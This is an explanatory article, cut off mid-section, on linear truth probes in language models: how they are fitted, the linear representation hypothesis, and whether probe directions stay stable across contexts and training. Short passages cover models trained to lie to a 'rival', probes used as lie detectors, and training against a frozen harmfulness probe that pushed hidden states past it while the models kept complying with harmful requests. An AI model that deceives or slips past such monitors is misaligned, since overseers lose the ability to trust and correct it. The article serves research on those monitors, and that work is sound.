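# Linear Probes of Model Beliefs: Do Probe Directions Work as Stable Coordinates?

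## How a probe reads a belief from a model's hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a neural network, meaning the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, one common kind of probe separates true statements from false ones. Researchers give the model examples of both, record its activity and fit a classifier to the recordings. If the classifier also correctly sorts statements it wasn't trained on, the model's activity must contain some information that correlates with truth. Many researchers go further and treat the classifier's score for a statement as a measure of what the model believes. Because the classifier is linear, it corresponds to a single direction in the space of possible activity, and its score looks like a position on an axis from "false" to "true".

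Probes are appealing in practice because their readings would not depend on the model's output being correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that a model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for pleasing human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. How reliable a probe's reading is depends on whether its direction keeps the same meaning across subjects, texts and versions of the model.

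### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic job is to predict the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

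$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

$h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The two additions come from the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Attention uses the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

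A model has a separate hidden state for each layer and each token, and these states differ in content. In "The city of Tokyo is in Japan.", the hidden state at the full stop can carry information from the word "Japan", but the one at "Tokyo" cannot, because attention only reaches backwards. Researchers therefore usually read the hidden state at the end of a statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) notes that only the final token has attended to the whole prompt.

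Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two mid-sized models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7b, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, one per token at each layer, or about 1.3 million numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state fix a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but averages, distances and angles follow the same arithmetic there. To find how far a point lies along a direction, one multiplies the point's numbers by the direction's, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

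### Making a truth probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for networks that classify images in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe has its own weights, and fitting it doesn't change the network.

A truth probe starts from a set of labelled statements, usually half true and half false, so that guessing scores 50%. Azaria and Mitchell took tables of facts and made each false statement by substituting a value from another row. For example, hydrogen's atomic number is 1 in the true version and 34 in the false one. Adding a set of general scientific facts brought the total to 6,084 sentences on six topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly used statements simple enough that the model very likely knew the answer, such as which of two numbers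 is larger, because a probe's failure might otherwise only reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. More recently, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote yes/no questions, ran the model on each question once with each answer filled in, and read the hidden state over the answer.

Researchers must also choose which layer and token position to read, and Marks and Tegmark did this by experiment. They asked a model to label a false statement that Chicago is in Canada as TRUE or FALSE, then ran it again while swapping in, one at a time, hidden states from a run in which the city was Toronto. Three groups of hidden states shifted the answer towards TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its punctuation, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.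 They interpreted the group at the end of the statement as holding its truth value, and in LLaMA-2-13B they read layer 15 at the closing punctuation mark.

Others try several layers and keep the best. With Llama 2, Azaria and Mitchell got an average accuracy of 83% from layer 16 and 71% from the last layer. When *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the experiment, the middle layers again did better. The reported score can be too high if the same statements are used to pick the layer and to test the probe. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer with the highest AUROC, a score explained below, on a held-out development set. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), Ding and Zhang chose the layer using questions that agree with common sense, then tested on questions that contradict it.

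After recording the hidden states, the researcher fits a classifier to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The choice of split matters a good deal. Marks and Tegmark held out a random 20% of a dataset when they tested a probe on the kind of statement it had been trained on. Azaria and Mitchell used a harder test, holding out a whole topic at a time, and accuracy at the same layer of the same model was 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements. A classifier can more easily memorise labels in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they also shuffled the true and false labels at random and fitted again. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, which suggests that the real labels matched some structure already present in the hidden states.

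Accuracy depends on a cut-off, the score above which a statement counts as true. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h^{\text{true}}) > s(h^{\text{false}})\big)$$

with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A value of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly and has them the wrong way round.

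A probe can rank true sentences above false ones fairly well and still have low accuracy if its cut-off is poorly chosen. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier for layer 28 on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Its AUROC was 0.76, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it was right only 64% of the time because it scored nearly every plausible sentence as true. They used about a third of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the others to 71%.

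### Three ways to find a direction

Logistic regression is the standard choice. It gives each entry of the hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted entries and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The list of weights $w$ is the probe direction, and $b$ shifts the cut-off. Take a toy hidden state with three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0.5, −2) and $b = 0.2$. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, so the probe gives the statement a 67% chance of being true. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

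$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part punishes confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidents of the training set. A hidden state can move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing the score at all, so the probe ignores everything in the other 4,095 dimensions.

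The class-mean difference needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}h)$$

Marks and Tegmark, who call this mass-mean probing, centre the data first, so they need no $b$. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they use $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h)$ instead. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their own class average, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. On the same data, the class-mean difference and the logistic-regression weights usually point in different directions.

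Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, does without labels. Burns and colleagues started from a fact about logic: a yes/no question cannot have both answers. They wrote out each question twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once "No" ($x^-$), and recorded a hidden state for each version. One trivial difference between the two is the final word, so they subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. Then they looked for a probe $p$, of the same form as in logistic regression, that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible over all the pairs:

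$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly but be useless, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless one of the two is near 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 twice, the terms are 0 and 0.25. Both terms are needed, because a probe that outputs 0 twice would satisfy the confidence term, but its consistency term would be 1. For a new question, the probe's score for the answer "Yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$.

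The two terms don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tested both orientations and kept the better one, which technically uses one bit of label information. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly (with its answers balanced between the options) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

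### How researchers came to speak of beliefs

Burns and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022 and described their aim as finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". They wrote of internal "beliefs", in quotation marks. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The word "beliefs" seemed to fit this result because the model's output had followed the bad examples but its hidden states apparently had not. This evidence comes from one model, because the wrong answers did not mislead most of the others.

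In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell claimed that their classifier extracts the model's "internal belief". Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether statements were true, even with a few solved examples, had done little better than chance. Their classifier was a small neural network with three layers, so it could draw curved boundaries and did not yield a direction. Marks and Tegmark used linear methods, which do yield a direction, and called it a "truth direction". In the larger models, their probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. By 2024 Schouten, Bloem and colleagues were using "belief probe" and "belief direction" as ordinary technical terms in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Levinstein and Herrmann were among the early critics, and found in 2023 that some of these probes failed on statements containing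 "not".

Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model that only predicts text might keep track of truth because this helps it predict the next sentence. For example, after a claim that the sun orbits the Earth, a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested a similar idea by training a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones and false with false. The model first memorised the individual facts and then, much later in training, began to separate true from false along a line. This shows one way a truth direction can arise, though large models may have acquired theirs differently.

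### Steering

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs, in the simplest case replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha\theta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the outputs of selected attention heads, the units that make up attention, and raised the truthfulness of the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful. Marks and Tegmark added a class-mean difference to the hidden states of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, and the model's TRUE/FALSE probabilities moved 85% of the way to those it gives for true statements. Unlike a probe score alone, such results are evidence that the direction affects the output, but they are weaker evidence that it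 represents truth. A direction that Marks and Tegmark took from text with likely and unlikely endings, where truth played no part, still moved the same model 70% of the way, perhaps because true statements in that test were also the probable ones.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Probing and steering both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues stated it in its popular form in 2022: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the input, such as its sentiment, language or truth. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the hypothesis requires a property to have a single direction, with the hidden state lying further along it the more strongly the property is present.

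The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The hypothesis is almost impossible to refute as a claim about some features, because anyone can reply that a failing feature was never one of those it covered. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is testable only once someone specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Their best illustration is a small network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. For the same board positions, linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy when the researchers labelled pieces as black or white, and 99% when they labelled them as "my piece" or "your piece".

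Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that people tend to conflate when they say a model "represents" a feature. One is that a probe can recover the feature from the hidden state, and the other is that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the first to working out a word from the ripples its block letters make when thrown into a pond. Being able to do this would hardly show that the pond represents the word. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

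If a claim about a direction holds only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, then a high score on held-out statements supports the direction under those conditions but does not show whether it works under others. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a fixed interpretation of a direction can mislead once the surrounding conversation changes. It is therefore unclear whether a direction that reads out beliefs in one setting is a stable internal coordinate.

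## What a direction must do to count as a coordinate

A probe that correctly sorts held-out statements is a readout, a rule that recovers a label from hidden states in the conditions where researchers fitted it. To count as a coordinate, a direction must also give each position the same meaning across a stated range of conditions. For example, "walk uphill" is a readout of north on a hillside that rises towards the north, but the same rule leads south on the far side of the ridge. Latitude is a coordinate because each value has the same meaning on both sides.

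Researchers treat a probe direction as a coordinate whenever they compare a statement's score at the start of a conversation with its score at the end, or compare scores from two versions of a model.

### What has to stay fixed

A linear probe's score is $s(h) = w^{\top}h + b$. For the score to work as a coordinate, both its axis and its meaning must stay fixed. For the axis to stay fixed, true and false statements must keep separating along $w$, true statements must stay on the same end, and the zero point, which $b$ sets, must stay at the boundary between the two groups. For the meaning to stay fixed, a high score must indicate truth and not some other property that accompanied truth in the training data.

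Some uses need less than this. AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, but an alarm that goes off whenever a score drops below zero also needs a stable zero point. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that chat formatting shifted a truth probe's scores, although at well-chosen layers true statements still mostly ranked above false ones. Training can also make a fixed boundary unreliable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a frozen harmfulness probe pushed hidden states across its boundary, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and a new probe could still detect the harmfulness.

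A claim that a direction is a coordinate also has to come with a range: which subjects, layers, token positions, contexts and stages of training it covers. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much the layer matters when the context changes. For each statement they took the difference $v$ between the hidden states for a true and a false answer, once with an accompanying passage in the prompt and once without, and computed the angle between the two differences:

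$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_{\text{with}} \cdot v_{\text{without}}}{\lVert v_{\text{with}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{without}}\rVert}$$

In all four models tested, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones and never reached zero. The early layers may have had no truth axis to turn, since truth probes usually did badly there. The angle could be near 90° anyway, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

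Adding the passage usually also lengthened the difference vector, which can push the scores of true and false statements further apart even if its direction doesn't change. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 and a score of 3 to 0.95, so anyone who reads the score as a degree of confidence needs the scale to stay fixed as well as the direction.

### Four changes in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how a frozen probe can go wrong. Ten true statements have hidden states at (1, 0) and ten false ones at (−1, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0) with $b = 0$. The score is the first entry of the hidden state, which is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Then conditions change, perhaps because a long conversation now comes before the statements or the developers train the model further. A researcher applies the old probe unchanged (the frozen probe)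 and also fits a new one to the new hidden states with the same labels (the refitted probe).

Suppose first that only four of the twenty statements move, two true ones to (−1, 0) and two false ones to (1, 0). The axis stays the same, and the frozen probe still classifies the other sixteen correctly. Refitting doesn't help, because the two displaced true statements are now at the same point as eight false ones.

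If the sign inverts, every true statement moves to (−1, 0) and every false one to (1, 0). The frozen probe then misclassifies all twenty, while a refitted probe with weights (−1, 0) classifies them all correctly.

The axis can also turn. If all true statements map to (0, 1) and all false ones to (0, −1), the first entry is 0 for every statement, so the frozen probe gives them all the same score and its accuracy falls to chance. A refitted probe with weights (0, 1) still classifies every statement correctly.

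Finally, the information can be lost. If all twenty statements go to (0, 0), no probe of any kind can separate them.

The table gives the AUROC of both probes after each change. It also shows how the refitted probe performs on the old hidden states.

| Change | True statements now at | False statements now at | Frozen probe, new states | Refitted probe, new states | Refitted probe, old states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
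| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Particular statements move | (1, 0), but two at (−1, 0) | (−1, 0), but two at (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sign inverts | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Axis turns by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Information is lost | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real hidden states scatter around their class averages, and a real axis may turn by less than 90°. If each group scatters in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and the axis turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe's AUROC is

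$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\cos\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the AUROC is 0.998 before any turn, 0.92 after a turn of 60°, 0.5 at 90° and 0.08 at 120°. An inverted sign is the same thing as a turn of 180°. It deserves its own name because it is much easier to repair: a handful of labelled statements will show that the scores need flipping, whereas a turn of 90° means fitting a new probe.

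*Beyond Fixed Directions* measured a turn, although for a different distinction. It compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good outputs. In both versions, probes separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine similarity between the old and new class-mean differences averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63°. In the two-dimensional example with $\sigma = 0.5$, a frozen probe would still have an AUROC of 0.90 after a turn of that size, so a low cosine does not by itself mean that the old probe has stopped working. The perfect refitted score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.99.

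### Telling the changes apart

When a frozen probe falls to chance, the obvious next step is to refit it, because a new probe can recover the information if the axis has turned but not if the information is lost. Results from real models are usually less clear-cut. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models lists that paired items with tasks and trained probes to recover which task went with a given item. Over the later stages of training, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for a frozen probe and to 79.2% for refitted probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that this gap does not justify attributing 7.8 points of the frozen probe's decline to a turning axis and the other 7.2 to lost information.

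Information can remain in a form that no linear probe can use. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0) and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports a case like this in real models. On a task that required comparing two tokens, probes that could multiply entries had AUROCs 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear ones. A refitted linear probe at chance therefore shows that the label is no longer linearly readable, but the information may still be present.

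Researchers can also conclude too early that information is lost, when only one direction has stopped carrying it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a new probe still recovered the variable after the first probe's direction was deleted from the hidden states.

A probe's weights depend on more than the difference between the classes, so comparing the old and new weight vectors can mislead, though it is quicker than running both probes. If the class averages in the two-dimensional example stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but the two entries now have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the best weights become proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second entry cancels some of the noise in the first. The weight vector has turned by 39°, but the class-mean difference hasn't changed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)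 describes a similar instability in 150 probes for success and failure on 25 tasks. The class-mean difference was stable for each task and layer, while the weight vector varied with the questions in the training set. Anyone who wants to know whether the classes themselves have moved should therefore compare class-mean differences too.

Control statements are ones that the change ought to leave alone, such as basic science facts when the conversation is about whether a chatbot is conscious. If only particular statements have moved, the controls keep their scores. If the sign has inverted everywhere, the axis has turned, or the information has gone, the controls fail too. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversation experiments, science questions roughly held their positions during a conversation about consciousness, but inverted when the user announced that it was "opposite day".

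In the table, four statements swap positions along an unchanged axis. If those four shared a topic, we could equally say that the axis's sign had inverted for that topic. We cannot distinguish these descriptions with controls alone, because the hidden states are the same under both. To choose between them, we need evidence about what the positions mean.

A crossed design tests the old and new probes on both the old and new models, giving four results. It is especially useful for catching false alarms. Suppose that both entries encode truth, with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), and that further training changes nothing. Differences between the probes' training samples could still give the old probe weights of (1, 0) and the new one (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, as if the axis had turned, but all four results are perfect because either direction works on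 either model. After a real 90° turn, as in the table, each probe works only on the model it came from. Sturgeon and colleagues used a crossed design on models they had fine-tuned to play historical figures.

### A relabelled thermometer

If someone replaces the Celsius scale on a thermometer with a Fahrenheit one, a room that used to read 20 will read 68. A rule such as "turn on the heating below 18" stops working, although the room is as warm as before. Hidden states allow the same kind of relabelling. Lee and Kondor considered two models that give identical output scores for every input. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that the hidden states make use of all their dimensions, they proved that the two models' final hidden states must be related by

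$$h' = Ah + c$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant shift. A probe for the first model becomes a probe for the second if one sets

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top}w, \qquad b' = b - w'^{\top}c$$

and it then gives every statement exactly the score it had before. The turned axis in the table could be a relabelling of this kind, in which $A$ rotates every hidden state by 90° and takes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

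The old direction is not a coordinate across such a change, just as the number 20 does not stand for one temperature on both scales. But the quantity it measured has survived, and the conversion rule gives the new direction without truth labels. This is better evidence of continuity than a successful refit, because refitting would also succeed if training had replaced the old distinction with a new one that happened to match the labels. Lee and Kondor transferred safety probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral. Their theorem covers only the last layer, and further training normally changes a model's outputs, though they also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

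### Two properties that coincide

A direction can pass every test in its training conditions because two properties always occur together there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, and the model is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so fitting a probe to either one gives the same weights. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is $a$, its AUROC for the called-for answer is $1 - a$.

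Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. But probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The first entry records the called-for answer and the second records the true bit. Ally trials sit at (1, 1) when the bit is 1 and at (−1, −1) when it is 0, so weights of (1, 0) and of (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. Rival trials sit at (−1, 1) when the bit is 1 and at (1, −1) when it is 0. On these trials, weights of (1, 0) have an AUROC of 0 for the true bit and weights of (0, 1) have an AUROC of 1. The failure of (1, 0) looks just like an inverted sign in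 the table, but the model has not changed, and the direction tracked the called-for answer in both sets of trials.

Jayabahu's comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties, because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, as well as labelled rival trials. This kind of fitting also did not produce a coordinate for truth in general. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been detecting a retained copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. When Jayabahu applied directions from the first version to this one unchanged, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

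Refitting a probe can also be misleading when properties coincide in its training data. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different sets of instructions for the game and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some instructions had inverted the truth axis. But a single probe, fitted under one set of instructions and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other fourteen. In the most extreme case, the frozen and refitted probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

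A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while a refitted probe tests what a new fit to the available labels will produce. A poor refitted score therefore does not always mean that the old direction has failed. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

### When a changed score is correct

For a direction to count as a coordinate, each position along it must keep the same meaning, but a statement's position can change, just as a thermometer's reading can change while its scale stays fixed. For example, the score for "The door is locked" should fall after a passage in which someone unlocks the door. If it didn't, the direction would be a poor guide to what the model now treats as true.

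The four displaced statements count as errors in the table's 0.8 because the labels stayed the same. If the change had made the two true statements false and the two false ones true, the labels should have changed as well, and the frozen probe's AUROC would be 1 with the new labels.

The right label for a belief probe is whether the model currently treats the statement as true, which can differ from whether it is true. Evidence for that label has to come from outside the probe, for example from whether the model relies on the statement in later reasoning. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what one takes a belief to be. Lampinen and colleagues think the changed scores in their conversations reflect a role the model is playing more than a change in its beliefs. If they are right, the same score could accurately measure the role but be wrong about the belief.

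## Many directions can read out the same fact

Comparing a probe direction before and after a model changes makes sense only if there is one direction to compare. But two researchers who probe the same layer of the same model with the same labels can get very different directions, because they used different fitting methods or training examples, or because one wanted a direction for steering. Both directions may still separate true statements from false ones well. A low cosine similarity between an old direction and a new one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much such directions differ when the model has not changed.

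### Weights and class means

A good probe direction puts the average true statement far from the average false one, compared with the scatter within each group. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the class-mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary, separately and together, among statements of the same class. Under weights $w$, the average scores of the two classes lie $w^{\top}\Delta\mu$ apart, and the scores within each class have variance $w^{\top}\Sigma_W w$. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the weights that maximise

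$$J(w) = \frac{(w^{\top}\Delta\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma_W w}$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$(w^{\top}\Sigma_W w)\,\Delta\mu = (w^{\top}\Delta\mu)\,\Sigma_W w$$

The two brackets are ordinary numbers, so $\Sigma_W w$ must lie along $\Delta\mu$. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $\Sigma_W$ gives the Fisher discriminant:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Marks and Tegmark get this direction by multiplying the class-mean difference by an inverse covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that logistic regression also finds it if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and there is plenty of data. With fewer examples than dimensions and almost no penalty on large weights, logistic regression instead tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes of training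 examples.

For bell-curved classes with a shared covariance, the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one has mean $w^{\top}\Delta\mu$ and variance $2w^{\top}\Sigma_W w$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma_W w}}\right)$$

The Fisher discriminant maximises this too.

Suppose that a hidden state has two entries and the class-mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The second entry has the same average for true and false statements, so it contains no information about truth on its own. But a probe can use it to cancel most of the noise in the first entry, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8. The calculation is

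$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

With weights of (1, 0), the classes are 1 apart and the scores have a variance of 1, so the AUROC is $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 0.76. Changing the weights to (1, −0.9) keeps the classes 1 apart but reduces the variance to 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19, which raises the AUROC to about 0.95.

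If the correlation changes to −0.9 and everything else stays the same, the best weights become (1, 0.9). Their cosine similarity to the old weights is 0.10, an angle of 84°, even though the average true statement and the average false statement have not moved.

| Weights | AUROC, correlation 0.9 | AUROC, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the class-mean difference | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
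| (1, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.95 |

A frozen probe with weights of (1, −0.9) gets worse here even though only the noise has changed, so its direction is not a stable coordinate across the change.

Weights can mislead even when nothing changes. The weight of −0.9 might suggest that true statements have low values in the second entry, which is wrong. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014. A classifier's weights are a recipe for extracting a signal, and they need not resemble the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. To recover that pattern, one multiplies the weights by the covariance $\Sigma_h$ of all the hidden states together. If true statements make up a share $\pi$ of the data, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^{\top}$, and for the Fisher weights $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ this gives

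$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

The bracketed term is again a scalar, so the pattern lies along the class-mean difference. In the example, $\Sigma_W$ maps (1, −0.9) to (0.19, 0), so the misleading second entry becomes zero.

### How far apart the directions are in real models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights and patterns of its 150 probes. The researchers took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. The probes predicted this outcome, not whether a statement was true. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B (an angle of roughly 73°) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (roughly 77°). The pattern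 and the class-mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

The researchers also measured how much the weights depended on the training questions. They divided each task's questions into five parts and fitted every probe five times, leaving out a different part each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For the two versions that agreed least, the median cosine between the weights was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, an angle of around 35°. For the class-mean difference, it was 0.99. Replacing a quarter of the questions can therefore turn the weights by around 35°, so a turn of that size after a conversation or a round of training is no evidence that the model has changed.

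Small datasets leave even more freedom. If a researcher has 1,000 training statements and hidden states with 4,096 entries, at least 3,096 independent directions are orthogonal to every training example. Adding any combination of these directions to the probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights sets these components to zero, but that choice comes from the method and isn't evidence about the model. New statements may well vary along these directions, so such an addition could change their scores.

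The mix of examples matters as well as their number. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, then made pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, coincide more and more often. Probes on two small language models identified the properties about equally well until the correlation within a pair reached 0.5, and worse as it rose further, presumably because the data then did less to distinguish one property's direction from a mixture of both.

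### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in the space alike, including directions in which hidden states hardly vary. Two sets of weights can differ a lot in such directions and still give almost the same scores. The Mahalanobis cosine allows for this by bringing in the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

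The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes' weights $u$ and $v$ is the correlation between the probes' scores. Its numerator is the covariance of the scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

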